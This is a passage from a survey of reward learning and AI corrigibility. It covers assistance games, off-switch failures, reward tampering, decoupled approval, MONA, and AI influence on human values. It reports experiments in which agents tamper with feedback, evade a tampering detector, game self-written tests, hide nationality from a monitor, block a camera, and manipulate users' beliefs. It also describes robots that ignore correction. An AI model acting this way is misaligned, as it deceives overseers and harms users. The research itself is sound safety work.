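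If the robot's model omits something the person cares about, however, the robot obeys less than it should and may do worse than a robot that follows every order. For example, if the person cares about noise but the robot's model includes only speed and cost, a sensible order to take the slow, quiet route looks like a mistake to the robot. Irrelevant extra features do much less harm. They make the robot more obedient than it needs to be, but it still eventually learns what matters. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend erring on the side of a more complex model.

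They also propose a test for whether the robot's model lacks a feature. The robot obeys the first few orders even if it disagrees with them. For each one, it estimates the person's preferences from that order alone and checks whether this estimate would have led it to do the same thing. With a suitable way of estimating, it almost always should, so if mismatches are frequent, the model probably lacks a feature and the robot goes on obeying. With a trial period of ten orders, this robot did better than one without the test when features were missing, and as well when they were not.

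*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how much damage a single programming error could do. In its example, a robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth $2 - 52\theta$, where $\theta$ is 0 or 1 with equal probability and only the person knows which. In 10% of cases, a sign error makes the robot compute $2 + 52\theta$ instead. It then expects either 2 or 54 from the risky action, both more than 1, so nothing the person says about $\theta$ can change its choice. The error coincides with $\theta = 1$ in 5% of cases, and the resulting loss of 50 contributes −2.5 to the expected value of the game. No outcome is worth more than 2, so the person would be better off without the robot, however well they gave their orders.

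Adding an off switch doesn't help if the robot decides whether to respect it, because the faulty robot has already concluded that shutting down would be a mistake. The theorem about off switches still holds, but it assumes that the robot has correct beliefs about the person's reward, and this robot's beliefs are wrong. People want an off switch for cases like this, in which the robot's reasoning has gone wrong.

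Carey proposes programming the shutdown response directly, so that safety depends on one small module that designers can verify rather than on the entire model of the person. In his example, this raises the expected value to 0.9. However, the protection fails again if the faulty robot can avoid the states where shutdown is possible. Hard-coded shutdown is therefore a useful backup, but it brings back the problem that the agent has a reason to avoid correction.

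Researchers only partly know how accurate the model has to be. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proves that standard methods guarantee a reward function whose optimal policies are exactly right only if they assume the correct discount rate and the correct probabilities for how the world changes. The paper notes that small errors will presumably lead to similar, if not identical, policies, but Carey's sign error shows that large errors can lead to very different ones.

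The counterfactual approach does not need a hand-written likelihood. If people revise the reward function in a stable and learnable way, the agent can learn from experience how they would have revised it under the safe policy. But this agent too can ignore a valid correction. Suppose a user discovers a flaw only because of something the agent did. Under the safe policy, the user would never have noticed the flaw or corrected it, so the agent disregards the correction.

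### Intrusive questions and late changes

An agent with an incentive to gather information may do so in ways that people would hate. Everitt and colleagues give the example of an agent that forcefully interrogates its user to learn more about their preferences. The definition of an uninfluenceable process allows this, because interrogation speeds up the agent's learning without changing what the person wants.

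Supporters can reply that the person's reward covers how the agent treats them as well as the final result, so a direct learner will count the distress as a harm. This is correct, but the agent has to know how bad the distress is before it starts asking. The benefits of information also build up over time and can outweigh the harm. If a better understanding of the user is worth 0.5 a day for 1,000 days, the total benefit is 500, and an agent that estimates the harm of interrogation at 100 will still interrogate the user. Designers would need to give the agent reliable knowledge of which methods are unacceptable before it learns anything else.

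Armstrong and colleagues identify a more basic problem with their own proposal. They write that a learning process "will almost certainly be riggable" if people can modify it while the agent is running. The agent's actions can affect whether and how people modify the process, which changes the reward function the agent should expect to learn. To make the process uninfluenceable, designers must settle a great deal in advance. Even the rule "ask a parent" requires definitions of "ask" and "parent" that the agent can't stretch. But people usually want to revise a reward function because they failed to foresee something, and they can't settle in advance what they didn't foresee.

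Everitt and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches. The agent learns about a fixed hidden reward but is TI-ignoring about changes to the learning process, so it has no reason to resist or encourage them. If the learning starts to go wrong, the user can replace it with a process that outputs the current implemented reward function. This seems the most promising reply to the objection, but it loses some of the original appeal because the agent seeks corrections within the learning process but is indifferent to corrections of the process itself.

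### Larger assistance games

Until recently, researchers had solved assistance games only in very small worlds, typically with about ten possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built a game with more than $10^{400}$ possible goals. An assistant helps a person build a house in a Minecraft-like world of 11 by 10 by 10 blocks, but only the person can see the plan. Both receive a reward of 1 whenever either of them correctly places or removes a block, and a reward of −1 whenever either does so incorrectly.

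PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, did badly at this. Early in training, most of the assistant's guesses were wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing. AssistanceZero separates guessing the goal from deciding what to do. A neural network predicts the house plan and the person's next actions, and a search procedure uses these predictions to look ahead. Working with a simulated person on unfamiliar houses, the trained assistant built about 27% of the house, compared with about 7% for the best PPO version, and cut the person's actions from 200 to 158.

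The assistant also needs a realistic model of the person. Laidlaw and colleagues tested eight such models against recordings of five people building houses. Models that only maximised reward built much faster than real people and predicted their actions poorly. Models that only imitated the recordings predicted well but built too slowly. The best model overall combined imitation with planning. Such a model is closer to real behaviour than a hand-written formula, though five people are a small sample.

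Real participants rated the resulting assistant's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5 on average, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate a human helper and 4.0 for an expert human. They were particularly impressed by how the first assistant handled corrections. If it had built the walls too high and the person removed a block or two, it removed the rest of the extra blocks. A direct learner should respond this way, since it treats the correction as evidence about the whole plan.

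The experiment provides less evidence about tampering, because the assistant's reward during training came from the true plan, which the researchers had on file. Most of what people want is not recorded this way. For chatbots, Laidlaw and colleagues suggest writing a large set of task descriptions, then using one language model to play the user and another to judge whether the assistant completed the task. An assistant that fooled the simulated user would still score badly with the judge. But the judge would itself be an implemented reward function, and the assistant could learn to exploit its errors.

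*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives the first efficient algorithms with guarantees for playing such games repeatedly. In each round, the person has a preference that the assistant can't see, the person acts, and the assistant responds. Over many rounds, the average reward approaches at least $1 - 1/e$, or about 63%, of what the best pair of fixed policies would have earned. The paper also proves that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share, unless a widely believed conjecture about computation is false. The guarantee requires the person to follow a prescribed algorithm too, which real users won't do.

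In this model, the person's preference may change from round to round, but the whole sequence must be fixed before the game begins. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove fundamental limits on learning to assist someone whose preferences can depend on earlier rounds. Those limits would apply to any assistant whose help changes what its user wants.

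## Making the feedback itself hard to corrupt

An agent that treats feedback as evidence needs an accurate model of how people give it, and an agent that relies on its current reward function needs that function to be roughly right. Designers can avoid both requirements by changing how they collect feedback so that no action can improve its own evaluation. The agent still maximises the scores it receives, people can keep correcting it indefinitely, and nobody has to recognise tampering when it happens.

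### Why corrupted rewards alone are not enough

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* describes the problem with a corrupt reward MDP, which adds a corruption function $C$ to an ordinary MDP. If $\dot R(s)$ is the true reward of state $s$, the agent observes

$$\hat R(s) = C_s(\dot R(s)),$$

with all rewards between 0 and 1. In most states $C_s$ changes nothing. In the paper's example, a house robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, so it observes a reward of 1 there whatever the true reward is.

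The paper proves a "no free lunch" theorem about such worlds. A policy's regret is how much less true reward it gets than the best policy for the world it is in. If the agent can't rule out any reward function or any corruption function, every policy's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst possible policy.

The proof pairs each world with a mirror image, in which the true reward is $1 - \dot R(s)$ and a different corruption function produces the same observations. The agent can't tell the two worlds apart, so it behaves the same way in both. Suppose a robot has 100 steps and observes a reward of 1 in the shower and 0 in the kitchen. In the first world these observations are correct, and in the mirror world the true rewards are swapped. A robot that spends $x$ steps in the shower and the rest in the kitchen earns $x$ in the first world and $100 - x$ in the mirror world. The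 best policy for each world earns 100, so the robot's regret is $100 - x$ in the first world and $x$ in the mirror world. At least one of these is always 50 or more, which is half the maximum regret of 100.

Some natural assumptions about corruption help surprisingly little. An agent that knows that at most two states are corrupt and that many states have a high true reward can still miss almost all the available reward, even if it treats observed rewards only as evidence, as a direct learner does. With ten potentially corrupt states, the loss can reach 0.9 per step.

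The agent learns about a state's reward only while it is in that state. If the shower corrupts every reading the robot takes there, the robot never gets one that contradicts the shower's high reward.

### Readings taken from other states

In decoupled reinforcement learning, an agent in state $s$ receives a reading $\hat R_s(s')$ of the reward of a randomly chosen state $s'$. Whether a faulty sensor corrupts the reading depends on where the agent is. If the sensor fails in the shower, for example, the agent can check the shower's reward from somewhere else.

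Suppose the robot can be in a workshop, a kitchen or a shower, and rewards are either 0 or 1. The robot knows that at most one of the three places corrupts its reward readings. The true reward is 1 in the kitchen and 0 in the other two places.

| Where the robot is | Reading for the workshop | Reading for the kitchen | Reading for the shower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workshop | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Kitchen | 0 | 1 | 0 |
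| Shower | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A standard robot gets only the readings on the diagonal, which are 0 for the workshop, 1 for the kitchen and 1 for the shower. Four reward functions fit these readings, because either all three are correct or exactly one is wrong. A decoupled robot can take the majority in each column, which is always right because at most one reading per column can be wrong. This gives the true rewards of 0, 1 and 0. With only two places, conflicting readings would produce a tie.

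If at most $q$ states are corrupt, the agent can learn every state's reward as long as it can observe each reward from more than $2q$ states, or from one state known to be safe, such as the laboratory that built the agent. A designer could provide such observations by having a person carefully evaluate a situation from time to time, or by letting the agent learn about values from stories.

The theorem guarantees only that learning takes a finite time. For a world with 100 states, four actions and an average journey of up to ten steps between states, the bound in the proof is about $4 \times 10^{19}$ steps. An agent that explores more efficiently should need far fewer, since the proof lets the agent move at random. Asking people about random states also wastes their time on situations the agent may never encounter.

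### Judging one action while taking another

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, keep the questions relevant by asking only about actions in the agent's current state. The person gives an approval score $\delta(s,a)$, which reflects how good action $a$ is in state $s$ once its later effects are taken into account. As in TAMER, the agent therefore doesn't need to add up future scores. Each step of decoupled approval works as follows:

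1. The agent samples two actions independently from its current policy $\pi_\theta$: an action $a$ to execute and a query $k$ for the person to judge.
2. It executes $a$, which leads to state $s'$.
3. The person judges $k$, and the agent receives the score $\delta(s,k) + c_{s'}$, where $c_{s'}$ is the corruption present in the new state.
4. The agent updates its policy as if it had taken $k$:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\,[\delta(s,k) + c_{s'}]\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s).$$

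If $k$ were always the same as $a$, this would be the COACH update. The corruption would then be higher whenever the agent tampered, and the update would reinforce tampering. Because the agent samples $k$ separately, the expected update splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}[\delta(s,k)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)] + \mathbb{E}[c_{s'}]\;\mathbb{E}[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)].$$

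Averaged over queries, the last factor equals $\sum_k \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(k \mid s)$, which is zero because the probabilities always sum to 1. The expected update is therefore the same with corrupted feedback as with honest feedback.

Suppose an agent is equally likely to work or tamper. The person gives work a score of 1 and tampering a score of 0, but tampering adds 10 to the next score. A positive update in the table makes tampering more likely.

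| Action executed | Action judged | Score received | Update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | Work | 1 | −0.5 |
| Work | Tamper | 0 | 0 |
| Tamper | Work | 11 | −5.5 |
| Tamper | Tamper | 10 | +5 |

The four cases are equally likely, so the average update is −0.25, the same as without corruption. An agent that gets feedback only on the action it executes sees only the first and last rows, which average +2.25, so it learns to tamper. Because the corruption cancels only on average, single updates range from −5.5 to +5 instead of from −0.5 to 0, and this noise slows learning.

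The proof covers additive, query-independent corruption, in which the executed action may raise or lower the next score by any amount, as long as the amount is the same whichever query the person judges. A button that adds ten points to every score fits this assumption. Uesato and colleagues consider the assumption too strong for many real settings because it excludes "self-aggrandizing" actions, which raise only the scores of queries about themselves.

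Suppose tampering in the example adds 10 only when the query is also "tamper". If the agent tampers with probability $p$, the average score for that query is $10p$, while "work" always scores 1. The expected update therefore discourages tampering only if $p$ is below 0.1. This fits a suggestion by Uesato and colleagues that the method may still work if such actions are rare enough. But an agent that starts with $p$ above 0.1 would learn to tamper more often.

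### The REALab experiments

In 2020, DeepMind researchers tested decoupled approval in REALab, a simulated 3D world in which the agent can tamper with its own feedback. REALab stores each score as the distance between two blocks, which the agent can push or carry. Moving one block corrupts only the next score, while moving the other shifts all later scores.

In the main task, the agent could collect small apples worth 1 each, then stand on a sensor that unlocked a door to a large apple worth 10. Taking the large apple ended the episode. Uesato and colleagues generated the approval scores with a neural network they had trained with secure access to the true reward. Its scores worked well for the apple task but did not account for tampering. The researchers counted an episode as tampering if the intended and observed scores ever differed by more than 10.

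| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard, with penalties from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Trained with secure rewards | 6% | 14.8 |

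The agent with secure rewards had nothing to gain from moving the blocks, so its 6% is presumably the rate of accidental contact. Ignoring future scores accounted for most of the improvement over standard reinforcement learning. The ordinary approval agents collected apples until they happened on a block, then moved it for the immediate gain. Decoupling removed most of the remaining tampering.

When Uesato and colleagues tested the detector on a standard agent it had not been trained on, it caught every episode with tampering. But an agent trained against the detector learned to alternate between the two blocks, moving each a little at a time, and tampered undetected in 46% of episodes.

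These results came from two training runs per agent, and most agents trained for about 100 million steps. No person could provide that much feedback or judge as consistently as the network did. REALab is also easier than working with people. Kumar and colleagues note that agents could solve its tasks without noticing the blocks, so the researchers had to place the blocks close enough for the agents to discover them. The blocks can shift all scores by a fixed amount but can't permanently raise the score of one action, so the experiments left out a lasting form of the corruption most likely to defeat the method.

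### Short-sighted agents with far-sighted overseers

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, develop the short-sighted half of this idea without the decoupling. MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". The agent chooses the action that maximises

$$r^I(s,a) + r^A(s,a),$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves later prospects. The overseer makes this estimate without seeing what the action leads to. The agent can still carry out long plans, but training rewards it only for steps that already look worthwhile to the overseer.

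MONA is meant to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent needs at least two steps together to get the undeserved reward. For instance, an agent might disable a camera now to cheat later. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits the first step with the later reward, which reinforces that step. Under MONA, disabling the camera can still raise later rewards, but the agent's objective for its current action excludes them, so it has no incentive to prepare such an exploit.

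Farquhar and colleagues compared the two methods on three tasks, using the same reward function for both. In one task, Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, wrote tests for a coding problem and then wrote code that had to pass them. A frozen copy of the model scored the tests for correctness but not for coverage. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent was writing the same trivial test ten times. When it had to write a sorting program, it tested only a list already in order and submitted code that returned the list unchanged. The MONA agent wrote code that sorted the list. It received less reward in training than the ordinary agent but did much better on separate, high-quality tests.

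In another task, the model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the loan using only the summary. The researchers constructed the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while cash flow did so only 70% of the time. An agent that ignored nationality could therefore average a reward of at most $0.7 - 0.3 = 0.4$. The ordinary agent exceeded this by writing more negative summaries for some nationalities, and a monitor looking for mentions of nationality almost never flagged them. The MONA agent scored about 0.4, and changing the applicant's nationality did not affect its performance.

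The remaining task, Camera Dropbox, involves reward-input tampering. An agent on a small grid should push one of two boxes into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it sees a box go in, but the agent can block the camera with one box and then push both in. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) re-examined the released data, in which ordinary training led to this behaviour in 91.5% of cases and MONA in none. With MONA, the agent did the task as intended 99.9% of the time. Farquhar and colleagues also started MONA from a policy that always blocked the camera, and the agent unlearned this behaviour in about the time it took to learn the task from scratch. MONA therefore does more than keep an agent from discovering the exploit.

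The protection fails if the approval depends on outcomes. In a variant of the loan task, a frozen copy of the model made the decision, and the result served as approval for the summary. The agent learned to write summaries that steered the copy towards decisions based on nationality. This rules out one of the easiest ways to automate the overseer, which is to run the plan and see how well it turns out.

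Heath tried another form of automation in Camera Dropbox, replacing the perfect overseer with simple trained classifiers. The best of these agents never blocked the camera, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. It had trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and most settings were run only once. As Heath points out, an agent that fails at almost everything has little opportunity to cheat. The classifiers gave separate estimates of how likely an action was to lead to intended behaviour and to hacking, so training them requires someone who can recognise hacking. MONA is attractive mainly because it should work without such a person.

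### Plans that the overseer cannot foresee

MONA's performance depends on the overseer's foresight. Farquhar and colleagues prove that the agent acts optimally if the approval equals the true long-run value of each action under the best policy. If the approval instead reflects what an expert would go on to achieve, the agent does at least as well as the expert. But the agent won't learn a good plan whose early steps look pointless to the overseer. Their example is "Move 37", which the Go program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol. Top players thought the move was a blunder, and people understood that it was brilliant only after the game.

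Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how much designers trust their measure of success. Suppose a strange plan scores 9 on that measure but an overseer expects only 5 from it, while a familiar plan is worth 6 by both the measure and the overseer's estimate. A MONA agent chooses the familiar plan, which loses 3 if the strange plan is really worth 9 but saves 15 if it is an exploit that does harm worth −9. MONA therefore does better on average if the chance of an exploit is above one in six. In Go the reward is exactly right, so the chance is zero and MONA would only make the program worse. Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA for the systems of early 2025, because developers could still detect and fix most reward hacking.

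Designers can recover some performance by letting the agent optimise over several steps, but in Camera Dropbox this made hacking more likely. They could also consult a better forecaster, such as a prediction market. In the loan task, however, traders might notice the nationality hidden in a summary and correctly predict a high reward. The overseer would then approve the summary without knowing why it would earn that reward.

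### When the feedback comes from a changed person

MONA does not remove the agent's incentive to influence the approval of its current action through means such as flattering the evaluator or making a harmful step sound sensible. Designers can choose steps small enough for a person to evaluate, but a very capable agent may be able to do a lot in one step.

Decoupled approval removes part of this incentive, because the agent executes one action and a person judges another. This works well for a robot, whose owner can judge a description of an action that never happens, but less well for a chatbot, because a person has to read an answer to judge it. A persuasive answer can influence its own score even if the chatbot never sends it to anyone else.

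Corruption that persists after the action causes a different problem. Suppose the cleaning robot's owner gives a thorough clean 5 and a quick tidy 2. If the robot's actions make the owner permanently more generous and both scores rise by 4, the difference is still 3 and the expected update stays the same. But if the owner comes to prefer the quick tidy and the scores swap, the robot will learn to do the opposite of what the owner originally wanted. Because the robot plans over a short horizon, it has no incentive to cause this change for the sake of later scores, but it also has no incentive to prevent or reverse it.

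The proof for decoupled approval assumes that the person's scores are accurate apart from the corruption, so its guarantee doesn't hold if their judgement has already changed. Kumar and colleagues define the true reward for a personal assistant by the user's idealised preferences before any manipulation, but once the user has been manipulated, nobody may be able to report those preferences. Collecting feedback in different places doesn't help, because the user gives the same altered answer in all of them.

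Designers could get feedback from people the agent has never influenced. These people would play the role of the safe state in the theorem about decoupled readings. They can judge whether a robot has broken a vase or lied about its work, but they are less able to judge whether this particular owner should prefer a quick tidy, or whether the owner's change of mind was a mistake.

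## When people's values change and the agent can change them

A cleaning robot's owner may come to prefer a quick tidy partly because of what the robot did. To call this change a mistake, designers need a standard that doesn't change with the owner, such as the agent's current reward function or a hidden preference behind the owner's feedback. Some researchers doubt that any such standard can determine whether the change was a mistake.

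*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to forget this and order fast food. Suppose the assistant caused this change. Its training rewarded Alice's future satisfaction, and it learned that soothing her health worries worked better than nagging her. Alice ends up truly satisfied, but her earlier self would have been horrified.

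### The case against a fixed hidden reward

*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews decades of evidence that people's preferences change. People plan to wait for a larger reward, then take a smaller one when it comes within reach. After choosing between two options, they often value the chosen one more than they did before, especially if they had no strong preference at first. They also favour a medical treatment more when a doctor describes it by its survival rate instead of the equivalent death rate. This last finding complicates reward learning, because the way a system asks a question partly determines the answer.

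AI systems already contribute to changes in people's values. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports an experiment in which short conversations shifted people's moral judgements, and the change lasted 14 days. In *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026), people who used a language model as a thinking partner changed their value priorities, but the effect had receded by the next task. Even a short-lived shift matters if the system collects its feedback during the conversation.

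Even if these changes are only noise around deeper, stable values that make up the hidden reward, Carroll and colleagues argue that designers could recover those values in only two ways. One is to build a model of the person that explains away every bias and change of mind, but earlier work has shown that nobody can do this in general from behaviour alone. The other is to put the person in a state of mind so well informed and impartial that their feedback needs no correction, but no real person can reach such a state. The argument suggests that designers will only ever have a series of learned reward functions that disagree with each other, though it doesn't prove that no true reward function exists.

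### A decision process in which the person changes

Carroll and colleagues model this situation as a dynamic-reward Markov decision process, or DR-MDP. It consists of

$$\langle S, \Theta, A, T, R_\theta \rangle,$$

where $S$ is the set of world states, $A$ the agent's actions and $\Theta$ the set of cognitive states the person can be in. A cognitive state $\theta$ covers anything that affects how the person evaluates events, including beliefs and moods as well as preferences. (Everitt and colleagues use $\Theta_t$ for the parameters of the agent's reward function, but here $\theta_t$ describes the person.) The transition function

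$$T(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t)$$

lets each action change the person as well as the world. Each cognitive state has its own reward function $R_\theta$, which can score any event, including events that happen while the person is in a different state. People do have such opinions: most would object now to a future in which someone had manipulated them into contentment.

A DR-MDP is normatively ambiguous if no policy is optimal under every reward function the person could come to have. An ordinary MDP cannot be ambiguous in this way, because it has only one reward function. Adding $\theta$ to the state of an ordinary MDP doesn't remove the ambiguity, because the designer still has to decide which of the person's reward functions to use to score each step.

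Carroll and colleagues define influence by comparing the agent's policy with one that always does nothing, $\pi_{\text{noop}}$. The natural reward evolution is the probability distribution over the sequence $\theta_0, \theta_1, \dots$ under $\pi_{\text{noop}}$. An agent influences the person if its policy produces a different distribution. An objective creates an incentive for influence if every optimal policy for it influences the person. This definition is broader than the one Everitt and colleagues base on causal diagrams, because it includes changes the agent causes only as a side effect.

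In the main example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories, which turns him into a conspiracy theorist, or do nothing, which returns him to his natural state. The two versions of Bob score each step as follows.

| What the system does | Natural Bob's score | Influenced Bob's score |
|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 10 | −100 |
| Shows conspiracy theories | −100 | 100 |

Suppose the system maximises the sum of the scores Bob gives at each step, according to his values at that step. Over $H$ steps, doing nothing earns $10H$. Showing conspiracy theories throughout earns −100 at the first step, while Bob is still his natural self, and +100 at each later step, for a total of $100H - 200$. Doing nothing scores higher over two steps (20 against 0), but showing conspiracy theories scores higher over three (100 against 30), and the gap grows with each further step. The process is normatively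 ambiguous because natural Bob wants the system never to show him this material, while influenced Bob wants it to always show him this material.

Changing the numbers may not solve the problem. Carroll and colleagues argue that if natural Bob gave the first step a score low enough to outweigh everything that follows, influenced Bob could raise his own scores in response, and the two could keep countering each other forever.

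A second story has the same numbers as Bob's. Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone, and an AI trainer can nudge her to exercise or leave her alone. While tired, she scores a nudge at −100. Once energised, she scores it at +100 and wants the trainer to nudge her even when she is tired. Many people would approve of the nudge and disapprove of what happens to Bob. But a rule that considers only states, actions and rewards must treat the two cases alike, so it will be wrong about at least one of them. Carroll and colleagues accept that the model leaves out whatever makes the cases different, but doubt that designers could ever record everything relevant for a system that talks to people about all parts of their lives.

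### Serving the person's first wishes

An obvious precaution is to score the whole future by the person's initial reward function, $R_{\theta_0}$, much as two-stage learning and current-reward optimisation do. This works well if the system starts with natural Bob. But if Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his preferences, the best policy under this objective is to keep him one. If he recovers by chance, the system will convert him again, against his wishes at the time. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Retraining the reward model from time to time may not help, because the system has kept Bob's preferences the same. In their more realistic example, a therapy chatbot learns what a user called Charlie wants while he still endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. It then encourages these patterns, which he might otherwise have come to question.

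The same objective can also lead an assistant to drive a person away from their initial values. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he isn't pursuing it. His assistant could motivate him to start. If he becomes a poet, he will hate it and score every step of that life at −10. An assistant that optimises Derek's initial reward function makes him a poet and keeps him one even after he has lost the ambition, because that is what he wanted at the start. An assistant that adopts Derek's latest values at every step, as a TI-ignoring agent does, stops encouraging him once he is unhappy, but by then it has already made him a poet.

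### Eight candidate objectives

Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways to choose which of a person's cognitive states should be used to evaluate the agent's policy. In the table, $r_t(\theta)$ is the score the person would give step $t$ if they were in cognitive state $\theta$, $H$ is the last step, and $EU_\theta(\pi)$ is the expected total score for policy $\pi$ if the person scored every step while in state $\theta$.

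| Objective | What the agent maximises, in expectation | Appeal | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | $\sum_t r_t(\theta_t)$ | The person living through a moment judges it | Pays the agent to make people easier to please |
| Final reward | $\sum_t r_t(\theta_H)$ | People often judge better in hindsight | Allows any influence that ends in approval |
| Initial reward | $\sum_t r_t(\theta_0)$ | The agent can't gain by changing the judge | Locks in early values, or makes Derek miserable |
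| Natural-shifts reward | $\sum_t \sum_\theta P(\theta_t = \theta \mid \pi_{\text{noop}})\, r_t(\theta)$ | Follows changes that would have happened anyway | Gives up on better changes, and still makes Derek a poet |
| Constrained real-time reward | $\sum_t r_t(\theta_t)$, using only policies that leave the natural reward evolution unchanged | Rules out influence completely | Also rules out helpful influence, often leaving only inaction |
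| Myopic reward | $r_t(\theta_t)$ for the present step only | The agent can't plan to profit from a changed person | Allows influence that pays at once, and limits what the agent can do |
| Privileged reward | $\sum_t r_t(\theta^*)$ for one chosen $\theta^*$ | Works if designers know the right judge | Someone has to choose the judge, and the agent may still push the person away from $\theta^*$ |
| ParetoUD | Any efficient policy with $EU_\theta(\pi) \ge EU_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}})$ for every $\theta$ | Leaves no version of the person worse off than inaction | One dissenting version can block everything else |

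Several rows loosely correspond to existing methods. A recommender system that learns to maximise engagement over time resembles real-time reward, because each click reflects the user's state at that moment. Training a chatbot on people's comparisons of finished answers resembles final reward, because raters judge an answer after reading it, when it may already have persuaded them. The same training looks more like myopic reward if each turn of the conversation, rather than each word, counts as a step. These comparisons depend on simplifying assumptions, including that the system can tell its raters' state of mind.

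The natural-shifts objective is meant to avoid lock-in without rewarding influence. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022) develops a related idea for "delicate state", its term for any part of the world that an agent can easily manipulate and where designers struggle to specify what they want. A person's political beliefs are an example. The method splits the world into a robust part and a delicate part. It removes the agent's incentive to control people's beliefs without answering the difficult question of which beliefs would be best.

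Removing the incentive makes the agent safe only if the delicate part is stable, meaning that an agent that isn't trying to change it won't do serious harm by accident. Carroll and colleagues note that the simulated recommender in the 2022 paper does not appear to be stable in this sense. Derek's case has a different problem. If the assistant does nothing, he keeps his ambition, so his natural values at every later step still favour poetry. Even after the agent has changed his values, it therefore serves the ones he would have had without it, at the expense of the ones he now has.

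### Long and short planning horizons

Since influence paid off for Bob only from the third step, designers might try to prevent it by shortening the agent's planning horizon. A theorem by Carroll and colleagues supports the worry about long horizons. It covers finite, deterministic worlds in which the person has two possible reward functions and the agent can permanently switch the person from the first to the second. Let $\bar r_1$ be the long-run average reward per step that some policy can earn after the switch, as scored by the changed person. Let $\bar r_0$ be the best long-run average without the switch, as scored by the original person. If $\bar r_1 > \bar r_0$, then for a long enough horizon every policy that maximises real-time reward makes the switch.

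This is because the cost of influence is limited while the benefit keeps growing. If changing the person costs $K$ in lost reward, the net gain over a long horizon $h$ is roughly

$$(\bar r_1 - \bar r_0)\,h - K,$$

which eventually becomes positive however large $K$ is. An agent that had to annoy someone at a total cost of 500 to gain one extra point per step would break even after about 500 steps. The theorem doesn't apply to people who drift back to their old values, or to objectives other than real-time reward.

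Short horizons also cause failures. In the clickbait example, a misleading headline gets more engagement now but leaves the user disillusioned, which lowers engagement later. A recommender that considers only the next click always chooses clickbait, while one that plans two steps ahead and replans as it goes chooses ordinary news. According to Carroll and colleagues, YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait. But a recommender that plans further ahead may also learn to form addictive habits in users, which takes more than one step.

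The relation between horizon and influence can be even less regular. In one example from Carroll and colleagues, the agent can't influence the person with a horizon of one step. With two to five steps, it can, but doing so loses more reward than it gains. Influence is optimal with six to fifteen steps and suboptimal again from sixteen onwards. A designer who tested the system only at five and twenty steps would miss the horizons where influence is optimal.

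It can also be hard to tell how far ahead a system is planning. Suppose a video site recommends whichever video its model predicts will lead to the longest viewing session, and repeatedly retrains the model on the results. Although each recommendation looks short-sighted, Carroll and colleagues argue that this cycle gradually improves the policy for the whole session and, with accurate enough predictions, arrives at the same policy as a long-horizon planner. So a short-sighted agent, such as MONA or TAMER, keeps its protection only as long as the scores it receives don't reward later effects on the person.

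### Asking every version of the person

Carroll and colleagues' own proposal, ParetoUD, tries to avoid choosing which version of a person should judge the agent's behavior. It calls a policy unambiguously desirable if every version of the person that the agent could bring about considers it at least as good as inaction. Among these policies, the agent must pick one for which no alternative is better for one version without being worse for another. This allows some influence, which matters because tutors and therapists are useful largely for the changes they make in people.

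The criterion protects Bob. Natural Bob scores $H$ steps of inaction at $10H$, and each step with conspiracy theories lowers this by 110, so he vetoes any policy that includes one. But tired Diana has the same numbers, so the criterion also forbids the trainer from ever nudging her. For Bob, Derek, Diana and the clickbait reader, the criterion permits only inaction (or the default news feed). The constrained real-time objective gives the same result in all four cases. Every other objective on the list does something that Carroll and colleagues themselves consider undesirable.

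ParetoUD is useful when a person's possible selves share an aspiration. In another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher, and every possible Taylor agrees that staying undecided would be worst. ParetoUD then requires the assistant to encourage one of the two careers, although it doesn't determine which. Kanwal and Tran's conclusion that robustness alone "collapses alignment into triviality" is therefore slightly too strong.

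However, such agreement should become rarer as agents become more persuasive. The criterion requires the agent to satisfy every version of the person that some policy could produce, even if the agent would never choose that policy. For example, an assistant that could turn its user into a fanatic has to satisfy the fanatic as well. As the range of possible versions grows, the criterion permits the agent to do less for its current user.

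### Past desires, future selves and transformative choices

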